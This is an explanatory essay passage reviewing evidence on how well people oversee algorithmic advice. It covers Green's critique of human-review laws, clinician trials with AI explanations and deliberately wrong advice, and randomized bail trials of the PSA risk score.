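Green thinks the trouble starts with rules that assume people can oversee algorithms effectively. He examined 41 laws, guidance documents and other policies on human oversight of government algorithms. Some restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, some stress the official's discretion, and others demand "meaningful" human input. He argues that agencies can easily evade the first kind by having someone approve the machine's decisions without reviewing them, and that the evidence does not support the other two. People can predict better with an algorithm's advice than without it, but when they depart from that advice they usually add more errors than they remove.

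Some new rules still require little of human reviewers. Just Tech's *Co-opting or centering the human worker in the digital age* describes a 2025 Virginia law that bars AI from making critical criminal justice decisions without "human involvement." A reviewer could meet that requirement even while increasing the number of errors from 100 to 105.

Green also argues that such rules do harm by making flawed tools look acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court worried about errors and bias in COMPAS, yet it let judges consider the scores at sentencing as long as they used their own discretion. It upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green finds this circular. Courts have no reason to use a score that isn't allowed to change any sentence. If it is allowed to, they need evidence that judges can tell good scores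 from bad.

Green's first charge is empirical, and it has exceptions. He cites a study in which child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors, and he accepts that better design could improve oversight. His second charge would hold even if reviewers were excellent. Detroit's police chief acknowledged that his department's facial recognition system was wrong 96 percent of the time. At that error rate, almost any review reduces errors. But out of 1,000 matches, a reviewer who rejected 90 percent of the wrong ones and only 5 percent of the right ones would still pass on 96 wrong matches and 38 right ones. Review would have removed most of the errors, yet most of the people still matched would be innocent. The formula shows whether review is better than no review, which is a much lower standard than whether police should use the tool.

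### The moral crumple zone

When an AI system with human review fails, the reviewer is often the easiest person to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the nearest human operator to the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the driver. The operator protects the technology by taking the blame for something she had little control over.

One of Elish's main examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The operators relied on a misleading reading, concluded that there was too much water, and shut off the emergency pumps. Within two weeks, a newspaper blamed the accident mainly on "human error" in a front-page headline. Elish accepts that the operators made it worse. But managers had put up with a recurring fault in the pipes and had told workers to cut corners when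 testing valves, and designers had built a control room with no direct indicator of the water level.

After Detroit police arrested a man based on a false facial recognition match, the companies behind the system blamed the officers for misusing it. The police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work, and the department disciplined the detective and his commanding officer. Green agrees that the officers should have investigated properly, but he considers the chief and the vendors more responsible because they chose to deploy a system known to perform poorly on Black faces in a largely Black city.

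The doctor in the invented sepsis case is in a similar position. The log links her to the hasty dismissal of the alert, but no one is named for the faulty connection that had already delayed it.

Fear of blame can also keep reviewers from using their own judgment. A doctor who expects to be punished whenever she overrides a correct output will start accepting everything, so both s and f will fall. A doctor who expects to be punished for every AI error she misses will override more often, so f will rise.

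### Proof before use, and responsibility for failures

Green proposes institutional oversight rather than removing the reviewer and letting algorithms decide alone. This starts with deciding whether an agency should use the tool at all. The agency would have to show in writing that the algorithm is trustworthy and suits the decision, and that staff can oversee it. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan. Green models this on a 2018 ordinance in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that requires city departments to get the city council's approval before using surveillance technology. An elected council could still approve a bad tool, but it would do so in public and with the evidence available.

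This would also change who answers for failures. Green says an agency should not blame its staff for failing to oversee a tool if it deployed the tool without evidence that anyone could. He would reduce their accountability but not remove it. The Joint Committee on Human Rights similarly objects to companies that develop AI and pass the liability to the organizations that use it. It wants responsibility to lie with whoever is best able to prevent the harm. These are recommendations, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* reports that the government had made no commitments when its deadline to respond passed.

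When several parties share responsibility, they can easily leave it to one another, so each needs a defined part. On the sepsis ward, the technicians, the managers and the doctor would each answer for their own part of the delay. Banks (2026), in *Humans-around-the-loop*, argues that oversight depends on relationships among colleagues, developers and affected people as well as on the lone reviewer. A doctor who can call the developer about a strange score, or ask a colleague for a second opinion, is more likely to catch an error than one working alone.

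The proof Green wants would come from experiments before deployment, first with members of the public and then with the professionals who will use the tool. A good experiment would compare people working alone, the AI alone, and people reviewing the AI. If people alone made 150 errors per 1,000 cases, the AI alone made 100, and people reviewing the AI made 105, a hospital could truthfully say that introducing the AI had cut errors by 30 percent. It would need the AI-alone result to see that human review had added five errors per 1,000 cases. The hospital could then improve the screen, or limit review to doubtful cases, and run the test again.

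Proof of this kind goes out of date because staff change how they use a tool as they get used to it, and vendors change the tool. The reviewer who cut errors from 100 to 90 began to add more errors than she removed when an update halved the AI's error rate, although she worked the same way as before. A hospital that had tested her only once would not have noticed.

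## Clinicians checking AI advice, with and without explanations

Researchers have run many such experiments with clinicians, some varying whether the AI's advice comes with an explanation and others varying whether the advice is right. The most useful ones report enough data to calculate both s (AI errors corrected) and f (correct AI outputs wrongly overridden).

### Heatmaps from a biased model

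In *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2023) tested whether explanations help clinicians notice that a model is biased. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each clinician read short descriptions of patients with respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease was to be the cause.

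Each clinician saw two cases without AI, three with predictions from an ordinary model and three with predictions from a deliberately biased one. About half of the clinicians also saw heatmaps of the areas that most influenced the model's predictions. One biased model predicted a high likelihood of pneumonia for patients aged 80 or older. Its heatmaps highlighted signs of age outside the lungs, such as low bone density, according to the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*.

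| Advice | Change from unaided accuracy of 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Ordinary model | +2.9 points |
| Ordinary model with heatmap | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heatmap | −9.1 points |

The heatmaps recovered about 2 of the 11 points lost with the biased models, but this may be due to chance, since the 95 percent confidence interval runs from a further loss of 2.7 points to a gain of 7.2. The heatmaps therefore did not fully undo the harm, although they may have undone more than half of it. With the ordinary model, the prediction alone added 2.9 points, and the heatmap added only 1.5 more.

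These averages don't give exact values for s and f. But biased advice led clinicians into errors they would not have made alone, and the heatmaps raised s little, if at all. To benefit from a heatmap, a clinician had to notice that the bright area lay on bone, realize that bone is irrelevant to diagnosing pneumonia, and then distrust the prediction.

### Heatmaps that improved accuracy

Heatmaps improved radiologists' accuracy in Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. The researchers asked 113 American radiologists to look for lung lesions on 50 chest X-rays each. All of them saw an AI score, and a randomly chosen group also saw a heatmap. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates on X-rays with and without lesions, was 83.8 percent with heatmaps and 79.1 percent without.

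The researchers ran a similar experiment with workers at a Siemens factory, who inspected images of electronic products for defects. Both tasks had only two possible answers, so overruling a wrong output always gave the right answer.

| Reviewers | AI errors corrected (s) | Correct outputs spoiled (f) |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists, score only | 57.7% | 27.6% |
| Radiologists, score and heatmap | 50.8% | 17.9% |
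| Factory workers, score only | 86.4% | 6.5% |
| Factory workers, score and heatmap | 96.9% | 1.4% |

With the heatmaps, the factory workers accepted more of the AI's correct outputs and overruled more of its wrong ones. The radiologists became more accurate only because they accepted more correct outputs, and they caught slightly fewer errors. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2026) attributes the radiologists' improvement partly to experts overruling more wrong outputs, but only the factory workers did that.

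If an AI were wrong in 20 percent of cases, the radiologists' rates would produce about 305 errors per 1,000 cases without heatmaps and 242 with them, compared with 200 if they accepted every output. However, the radiologists' errors were less dangerous than the AI's. The AI alone missed 28.6 percent of the X-rays with lesions, while radiologists in both groups missed 9.6 percent. The radiologists raised more false alarms. The balanced accuracy figures imply that they flagged about 32 percent of the healthy X-rays without heatmaps and 23 percent with them, compared with 7 percent for the AI alone. Fewer healthy patients therefore faced unnecessary follow-up when radiologists had heatmaps.

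### Explanations in words

Language models can explain a diagnosis in sentences, which a doctor might find easier to assess than a heatmap. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each, with scans and a short description. A control group worked without AI. The others received advice from GPT-4, an older OpenAI model, in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a ranked list of five diagnoses with brief justifications, or step-by-step reasoning toward one diagnosis.

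Radiologists who saw the model's step-by-step reasoning were the most accurate, scoring 12.2 points higher than the control group and 7.2 points higher than the group that saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasoning helped doctors recognize the model's mistakes, but their own breakdown of the results gives little support for this.

| Form of advice | Followed when the AI was right | Followed when the AI was wrong |
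|---|---|---|
| Bare diagnosis | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Ranked list (top item) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| Step-by-step reasoning | 91–94% | 30% |

The ranges show how the rates varied with the correctness of the accompanying text. Radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with full reasoning as with a bare diagnosis. The reasoning mainly made them more willing to accept correct advice, which lowered f. The heatmaps had also lowered f for the radiologists looking for lesions. The table doesn't give s directly, because the radiologists typed their own diagnoses and could replace one wrong answer with another.

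GPT-4 was also right slightly more often when it reasoned step by step (80 percent of cases) than when it gave only a diagnosis (75 percent). When Spitzer and colleagues kept only the cases in which all three forms of advice were equally right or equally wrong, they found no significant benefit from the reasoning. A separate analysis that adjusted for GPT-4's correctness still favored the reasoning.

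The ranked list did badly, perhaps because a list of five possibilities looks complete. A radiologist who sees that none quite fits may still choose the best of the five instead of looking for another.

Experience can protect doctors from being misled by a persuasive explanation. In a study published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, Orson Xu and colleagues tested an AI that explained its skin diagnoses in plain language, with nearly 800 participants including laypeople, medical students and primary care physicians. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, an account by Xu's department at Columbia University, reports that with these explanations, laypeople's accuracy rose by about 13 percent when the AI was right and fell by about 21 percent when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave a convincing rationale for bad advice.

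Medical students deferred to wrong advice more than experienced doctors did. Xu suggests that experts test an explanation against what they already know, while novices may treat it as evidence. If so, s depends heavily on who reads the explanation, and a hospital should not assume that a result for senior doctors applies to its trainees.

### When the explanation is wrong

An explanation can be bad even when the advice is good. *Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) studied this with an AI that recommends insulin doses at Zhongshan Hospital in Shanghai. Like SHAP, its explanations show how much each input contributed to the recommendation, but they also do this for pairs of inputs, such as a past insulin dose and the blood sugar reading that followed it.

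Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 cases, first alone, then with the AI's dose, and finally with the dose and an explanation. Their average distance from an expert panel's dose was 1.14 units alone, 1.01 with the AI's dose and 0.89 with both. The last improvement was not statistically significant. The clinicians saw the same cases in each round, at least a week apart, so practice may account for some of the improvement. Their confidence rose at each step, from 7.2 to 7.8 to 8.5 out of 10. The senior clinicians also became more confident, although their accuracy hardly changed.

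He and colleagues then shuffled the explanations in 10 cases, so that each input appeared with another input's contribution. They kept the AI's doses the same and did not tell the clinicians about the change. The benefit of the AI, measured by combining accuracy and confidence, shrank and in some cases reversed, especially for junior clinicians. This suggests that a nonsensical explanation can raise f by putting people off a good recommendation, or can at least make them less sure of it. It also shows that the clinicians were reading the explanations, although 10 cases and eight people are too few to estimate the size of the effect.

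The normal explanations may also hide the dosing model's errors from doctors. A panel of doctors had identified explanations that conflicted with medical knowledge, and the engineers had added constraints to prevent them. Afterward, 81 percent of the inputs that experts considered most important appeared in the top ten, up from 59 percent. But the constraints changed only the explanations, not the dosing model. If the model raises a dose for a bad reason, a constrained explanation may give a good reason instead, and the doctor loses a chance to catch the error.

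### Why explanations help in some trials

Results are mixed across the wider literature. In their review, *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, Jackson, Brown and colleagues (2026) found 13 studies that measured how explanations affect clinicians' performance with AI. Five found an improvement, six no effect and two harm. Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, identified 53 studies of explanations or displays of uncertainty. In 38, researchers reported that these made the AI easier to interpret or diagnoses more accurate. In 22, they found that some formats increased mental effort or made people rely on the AI too much. Such counts give a small study as much weight as a large one. Most of the research also measures short tasks rather than patient outcomes, and only two of the 45 studies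 in Jackson and colleagues' review took place in real clinical settings.

One likely reason for the split is that some explanations are easier to verify than others. The factory workers had a picture of a faultless product beside each image, so a heatmap showed them which component to compare. A radiologist has no such reference when deciding whether a highlighted shadow is a lesion. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a 2026 review of medical education, reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to check.

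The insulin study suggests that the quality of the explanation also matters, but an accurate explanation is not enough. In the biased-model trial, the heatmaps correctly showed that the model was using irrelevant features, and clinicians still followed its advice.

The type of task probably also matters. A heatmap shows people where to look, which helps when they are searching for a lesion or a missing component. Working out why a patient cannot breathe means weighing the history, laboratory results and X-ray together, and highlighting an area of the X-ray does not help much with that.

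A trial's results also depend on how often the AI is wrong. If explanations mostly make people accept more advice, they will look helpful when the advice is good and harmful when it is bad. With the radiologists' values for s and f, heatmaps would reduce total errors for an AI that was wrong in 20 percent of cases but increase them for one that was wrong in 70 percent, so two trials of the same heatmap could correctly reach opposite conclusions. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which explanations made clinicians accept correct advice more often, and three in which they lowered performance when the advice was wrong.

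### Wrong advice from a trusted system

Other experiments vary the correctness of the advice rather than the explanation. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a 2026 review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, describes one in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, which built trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

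| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong (s) |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Very experienced radiologists corrected more than twice as many errors as inexperienced ones, but still fewer than half. f was similar in all three experience groups, at between 18 and 20 percent.

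In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Qazi and colleagues studied 44 physicians in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course in AI that included how to evaluate its output critically. In the summer of 2025, each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from ChatGPT. Half the physicians could see error-free recommendations. For the other half, the researchers had inserted errors into the recommendations for three of the six cases. About 70 percent of each group consulted ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

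| Measure | Error-free advice | Errors in three of six cases | Raw difference | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 11.6 points | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Correct top diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 14.4 points | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The raw difference is one group's average minus the other's. The adjusted difference comes from a statistical model that accounts for other factors, and this can change the result noticeably with only 22 physicians in each group. The loss is substantial by either measure.

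The averages also understate the effect of the errors, because half the cases had none. If the physicians did equally well with correct advice in both groups, those who received flawed advice chose the right top diagnosis in about 62 percent of the cases with errors. That figure would be s, and f would be the 9.5 percent of cases in which physicians with correct advice still chose wrongly. All the participants had taken the course, so the trial does not show whether untrained doctors would have done worse. Jackson and colleagues found no study in which knowing more about AI improved clinicians' performance with it.

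Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that any wrong information would have the same effect. A doctor who received a false laboratory result, or a mistaken opinion from a colleague, would also make more errors. This is a fair objection to calling the result automation bias, because the trial compared wrong advice with right advice. It had no group that worked without advice and none that received the same errors from a person. People may even trust a person more than an AI. Jackson and colleagues cite two studies in which clinicians with negative attitudes toward AI accepted advice more readily when they thought it came from a human.

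The reply does not make the low s less worrying, because a patient with the wrong diagnosis is no better off if a colleague would have misled her doctor too, but it does affect the remedy. If doctors defer to machines in particular, warnings about AI might help, but if any plausible mistake can mislead them, they need a quick way to check a claim. The AI's mistakes may also spread further than a colleague's, because many hospitals can use the same model.

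### A traffic light for each recommendation

Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) ran a second trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, to try to reduce the harm. Seventy-two AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with optional advice from a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1, and the researchers again inserted serious errors into the advice for three cases. One group saw only the advice. The other also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic-light color for each recommendation. The rating averaged scores from three language models of different families.

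The group with the traffic-light ratings scored 7.6 points higher on diagnostic reasoning, with a 95 percent interval from 1.4 to 13.9. The researchers call the ratings a behavioral nudge, a term that usually describes a change in how people see their options. But the ratings also gave the physicians new information, in effect three second opinions, which may explain the improvement. Those opinions are most useful when the other models do not share the first one's mistakes. A model may miss an error that it would have made itself, even if it easily spots one that a researcher has planted.

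The 7.6-point figure combines cases where the advice was right with cases where it was wrong. A red light on a bad recommendation would raise s, and a green light on a good one would lower f. A hospital would want to know how much each effect contributed and what doctors do when the light is wrong.

### Forming a view before seeing the advice

A more familiar remedy is to have doctors record their own answer before seeing the AI's, which Green reports can improve decisions. Psychologists call this kind of technique cognitive forcing, because it forces people to think before they accept a suggestion. The Columbia study appears to support it, since clinicians who saw the AI's suggestion first deferred to it more, especially when it came with a written explanation.

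Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, found no such benefit. They asked 48 participants, including 18 final-year medical students, to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. Half the participants saw the AI's answer first, and half gave their own answer first and could then revise it. The researchers told everyone that the AI was 96 percent accurate, but made its accuracy fall from 90 percent in the first ten cases to 60 percent in the next ten, 50 percent in the third ten and zero in the last ten.

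Participants' accuracy fell from 81 percent in the first block to 58 percent in the last. Every AI answer in the last block was wrong, so accuracy there is the share of wrong answers that participants corrected. Those who saw the AI's answer first corrected 65 percent, while those who had formed their own view first corrected 52 percent, barely better than chance.

In the first block, the AI made one error in ten cases, and the participants made nearly twice as many on average. They must therefore have replaced between 10 and 21 percent of its correct answers with wrong ones, depending on how many participants corrected its one error.

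The people who answered first kept their ability to hear a murmur, since their initial answers stayed about equally accurate throughout. In the last three blocks, their revisions made their answers worse. Their confidence in their own judgment also fell faster than their trust in the AI. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that the advertised accuracy led participants to doubt themselves when they disagreed with the system. Afterward, only six of the 48 mentioned that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did so when the researchers asked directly about changes.

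A real system would rarely fail so quickly or completely. In the last block, the researchers also mismatched the sound and the picture of each heartbeat, which may have confused people. Each group had 24 participants, so the trial is better evidence that forming a view first does not reliably help than that it does harm.

This result can be compatible with Columbia's. Deference is harmful only when the advice is wrong, and Jackson and colleagues cite a study in which clinicians performed better when they saw the AI's recommendation first. To decide when to show the recommendation, a hospital needs to know how the timing changes both s and f.

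Schlicker and colleagues argue that hospitals and developers should share the job of detecting AI malfunctions. One doctor with ten recordings can hardly tell an AI that is right 90 percent of the time from one that is right 60 percent of the time, but a hospital could spot a drop in accuracy in its decision logs.

### Ignoring correct advice

Doctors also lose much of the potential benefit of AI by rejecting correct advice. *Artificial Intelligence‐assisted Endoscopy and Examiner Confidence* (Roser, Meinikheim and colleagues, 2025) analyzed how 22 endoscopists judged videos of Barrett's esophagus, a change in the lining of the gullet that can lead to cancer. The endoscopists looked for cancerous or precancerous growths with and without AI. The table compares their answers in 1,034 decisions.

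| Endoscopist's answer | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right without AI, right with it | 629 | 50 |
| Wrong without AI, right with it | 86 | 5 |
| Right without AI, wrong with it | 11 | 20 |
| Wrong without AI, wrong with it | 154 | 79 |

The endoscopists ended up wrong in 165 of the 880 decisions in which the AI was right (f = 19 percent) and right in 55 of the 154 in which the AI was wrong (s = 36 percent). Their error rate was 31 percent without AI and 26 percent with it, while the AI alone had an error rate of 15 percent. These rates would differ in ordinary practice, where far fewer than half of videos show growths, compared with about half in this study.

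In 154 of the 165 cases, the endoscopists had already made the mistake without AI and kept to it. They seldom gave up a right answer when the AI agreed with it. According to the paper's abstract, 9 percent of initially correct diagnoses became incorrect, but that figure is the share of all changed diagnoses that went from right to wrong despite correct AI advice (11 of 122). The actual share of initially correct diagnoses that became wrong was about 4 percent (31 of 710).

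When Roser and colleagues interviewed the endoscopists, many could not say why they had disregarded the AI, except that it "did not feel right." Specialists in Barrett's esophagus were less likely than the other endoscopists to change a wrong answer after the AI gave them correct advice.

The same problem appears in other specialties. *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis* examined how five cardiologists used AI to detect a badly narrowed heart valve on ultrasound. None accepted its advice consistently, and those who accepted more of it generally improved more. Their average AUC rose only from 0.865 to 0.883, a difference that could be due to chance. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with a language model scored 76 percent and those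 without it scored 74 percent, which could also be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it.

In such cases, a more persuasive explanation could improve care even if it didn't help doctors catch errors. The radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning benefited in this way.

### Losing the skill to check

Clinicians who use AI may also get worse at working without it. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centers, before and after the centers introduced AI to highlight possible growths in the bowel. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4 percent (226 of 795) to 22.4 percent (145 of 648).

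A fall of six percentage points matters because removing an adenoma can prevent cancer. But the study was observational and compared different patients at different times, so the later patients may have had fewer adenomas. The centers also performed many more colonoscopies in the later period, so the doctors may have been more tired or hurried. A stronger study would randomly assign some doctors to use AI for several months and others to work without it, then test both groups without AI.

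Short experiments cannot settle whether using AI erodes doctors' skills. In the Barrett's esophagus trial, endoscopists who used AI first and then worked without it became less confident but no less accurate. That is reassuring about the immediate effect, but skills may fade over months as doctors search less carefully.

If skills do fade, s will fall, because the doctor has to find any growth that the AI misses. This is another reason for a hospital to repeat its tests of human review. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that having doctors form their own view first may help preserve their skills, even though it did not improve accuracy in their experiment. Alternatively, a hospital could schedule some colonoscopies without AI and track each doctor's detection rate, but it would miss any adenomas in those patients that only the AI would have found.

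## Judges and police officers checking AI outputs

In studies with doctors, researchers can usually tell whether a diagnosis was right, because experts or later tests establish what was wrong with each patient. Bail decisions are harder to check because researchers can see whether a defendant returns to court only if the judge releases him.

### Outcomes that nobody sees

The decision researchers want to evaluate also determines which outcomes they can observe, which is called the selective labels problem. Suppose judges release 700 of 1,000 defendants, and 140 of those released miss court. Those 140 releases were mistakes and the other 560 were correct. But researchers cannot observe how many of the 300 jailed defendants would have missed court if released. It could be 30 or 200. Without that number, they cannot count the judges' errors or calculate s (the share of AI errors judges correct)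 and f (the share of correct AI outputs judges wrongly override).

One shortcut is to assume that detained defendants would have behaved like released defendants of the same age and criminal record. But Dyevre and Shahvaroughi point out that judges also react to things missing from the data, such as remorse or a gang tattoo. If these are signs of real risk, the detained defendants are more dangerous than their records suggest, and the shortcut makes the judges look too harsh.

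A randomized trial offers a better solution. If chance decides which judges see an AI recommendation, the two groups of defendants should contain the same share of people who would behave well if released. Each of those people ends up in one of two places:

people who would behave if released = correct releases + unnecessary detentions

The left-hand side is the same in both groups, so any rise in correct releases means an equal fall in unnecessary detentions. If 560 of every 1,000 defendants are correctly released without the AI and 580 with it, the AI group has 20 fewer unnecessary detentions per 1,000, even though nobody knows how many there were in either group.

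### The Dane County trial

Ben-Michael and colleagues used this reasoning to study the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), the nine-factor pretrial score, in Dane County, Wisconsin. From mid-2017 to the end of 2019, court staff calculated the PSA for every case. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) explains that the judge received a printout only if the case number ended in an even digit. The printout gave the scores, the recommendation, and the age and criminal history behind them. In every case, the judge had a police officer's sworn account of the arrest, and lawyers sometimes told the judge about the defendant's job or family.

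The judge then chose between cash bail and a signature bond, which requires only a signed promise to return. The table compares these choices with the PSA's recommendations in 1,891 first arrests, about 40 percent of the cases in the trial.

| Judge's decision | PSA recommended signature bond | PSA recommended cash bail |
|---|---|---|
| **Without the PSA:** signature bond | 510 (54.1%) | 195 (20.7%) |
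| **Without the PSA:** cash bail | 89 (9.4%) | 149 (15.8%) |
| **With the PSA:** signature bond | 543 (57.3%) | 162 (17.1%) |
| **With the PSA:** cash bail | 70 (7.4%) | 173 (18.2%) |

Judges who saw the PSA agreed with it in about 75.5 percent of cases, compared with about 69.9 percent for judges who did not see it. A court that measured agreement only after adopting the tool might think judges were following it in three out of four cases, when they would have made most of the same decisions without it. Judges chose a signature bond 705 times in each group. The PSA therefore made them stricter with some defendants and more lenient with others, and the two effects canceled out.

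Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the decisions' overall error rate, in the share of defendants who got a signature bond and then misbehaved, or in the share who got cash bail unnecessarily.

The researchers also estimated what would have happened if the court had followed the PSA automatically. In most disagreements, the judge had chosen a signature bond where the PSA recommended cash bail, so the researchers could see how those defendants behaved. They could not see this in the fewer cases where the judge was stricter, so they calculated a range instead of a single figure. Even with this uncertainty, following the PSA automatically would have led to unnecessary cash bail more often than the judges' decisions did.

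A county might accept more unnecessary bail in return for fewer missed court dates or crimes, so the researchers varied how much each error counted. For missed court dates, the judge alone was clearly better if one unnecessary cash bail counted at least 1.63 times as much as one missed date. For violent crime, the threshold was 0.35. Below those weights the evidence was inconclusive, and the PSA alone was not clearly better at any weight from 0.01 to 100. The researchers also asked Llama 3, an older language model, to decide the same cases from the PSA's inputs. It too imposed more unnecessary cash bail than the judges.

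Griffin, Danser and colleagues (2024) summarize the final results in *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF*. Where the PSA noticeably affected bail decisions, it moved them toward its recommendations. For example, among defendants with a new-arrest score of 5 out of 6, 45 percent received a signature bond when the PSA was available, compared with 58 percent when it was not. But 28 percent of all defendants in the PSA group later faced new criminal allegations, compared with 27 percent in the other group, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The tool also made no significant difference to missed court dates, days in jail or racial fairness.

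Griffin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons. The PSA may not have predicted well in Dane County, where people with high scores missed court only modestly more often than people with low scores. Cash bail may also rarely change what people do. They estimate that only about 5 percent of defendants would misbehave on a signature bond but not on cash bail. If that is right, even a perfect prediction tool could have prevented misconduct by only about 50 of every 1,000 defendants.

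### A second trial, with harsher judges

The second explanation shows a weakness in the usual way of counting errors. If a defendant would miss court on a signature bond, the Dane County analysis treats cash bail as the correct decision, even if he would miss court on cash bail too. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) proposes judging a decision by what would happen under each alternative, and divides defendants into four types.

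| Type | Rearrested if released without bail? | Rearrested if given cash bail? | Effect of cash bail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | No | No | Unnecessary |
| Preventable | Yes | No | Prevents a crime |
| "Hopeless" | Yes | Yes | Makes no difference |
| Backlash | No | Yes | Leads to a crime |

Cash bail is useful only for the second type, but a risk score cannot separate that type from the third, because both would be rearrested if released without bail.

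Imai and colleagues tested this approach on a PSA trial with 9,855 cases in four Utah counties. Utah judges set bail from written files, without a hearing, so the researchers could obtain nearly everything the judge had read, including the police officer's account. They could then compare similar defendants who received different decisions, with less risk that the judge had seen information that was not in the data.

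The PSA was generally harsher than judges in Dane County but much more lenient than judges in Utah. Without the tool, Utah judges imposed cash bail when the PSA would have recommended release in 52.7 percent of all cases. With it, that share was 46.1 percent, and the share of defendants released without cash bail rose from about 18 to 24 percent. Local formulas and judges' habits differ, so a county cannot predict from another county's trial whether the tool will make its judges stricter or more lenient.

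Whether the Utah decisions improved depends on how undesirable someone considers cash bail itself. The more undesirable they consider it, the stronger the case for showing judges the PSA. If they have little objection to cash bail, the results are often ambiguous or favor the judges alone.

### Judges who override an algorithm

Neither trial shows how much individual judges differ. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023; published in the *Review of Economic Studies* in 2025) examines these differences among 62 judges in a large mid-Atlantic city, where judges receive a recommendation from a different risk tool and often override it.

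A strict judge usually sees less misconduct than a lenient one because she releases fewer people. To compare judges' skill rather than their strictness, Angelova and colleagues matched each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 70 percent, the algorithm releases the 70 percent with the lowest risk scores. If the defendants released by the judge misbehave more often than those the algorithm would have released, her overrides have increased misconduct.

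The selective labels problem also applies here, because the algorithm would release some people whom the judge detained. Angelova and colleagues estimated how these people would behave if released, using the fact that the court assigns cases to judges almost at random. In an invented example, judges who release 80 percent of the low-scoring defendants see 13 percent of those released misbehave, and judges who release 90 percent see 14 percent. Extending this trend suggests that 15 percent would misbehave if judges released them all. If 18 percent of the defendants released by the judge being evaluated misbehave, her overrides have added three percentage points to the misconduct rate.

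In the real data, overrides raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 points, or about 15 percent. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and nearly 70 percent did no better than if they had overridden it at random. The other 10 percent beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness.

The estimates rely on extending that line correctly, and on the assumption that judges should aim only to prevent missed court dates and new crimes, which is the only aim the law in this city allows them. Angelova and colleagues found similar results when they drew the line in other ways and when they defined misconduct differently.

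### What the better judges did differently

The better judges overrode the algorithm about as often as the others, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar demographics, politics and experience, though they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that the algorithm lacked.

To test this, Angelova and colleagues trained a new algorithm to imitate the judges' decisions using only recorded facts. The better judges outperformed the algorithm's imitation of them, so whatever else they noticed about defendants was helping them. The weaker judges did worse than their imitations, which suggests that the additional information mostly distracted them.

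For example, the weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little about risk, and too little to aggravating circumstances, which are more predictive. They also became harsher toward low-risk defendants after another defendant whose case they had handled was arrested for a serious violent crime while awaiting trial. In a survey, they put far more weight on demographic factors such as race than the better judges did. The better judges paid more attention to mental health, drug use and what a defendant could afford, and they more often ordered treatment or counseling instead of setting bail.

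Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a similar pattern in earlier research by Kleinberg and colleagues, where judges were most likely to release high-risk defendants when the current charge was minor, and to treat low-risk defendants as dangerous when the charge was serious. In both studies, judges seem to have overreacted to whatever was most vivid.

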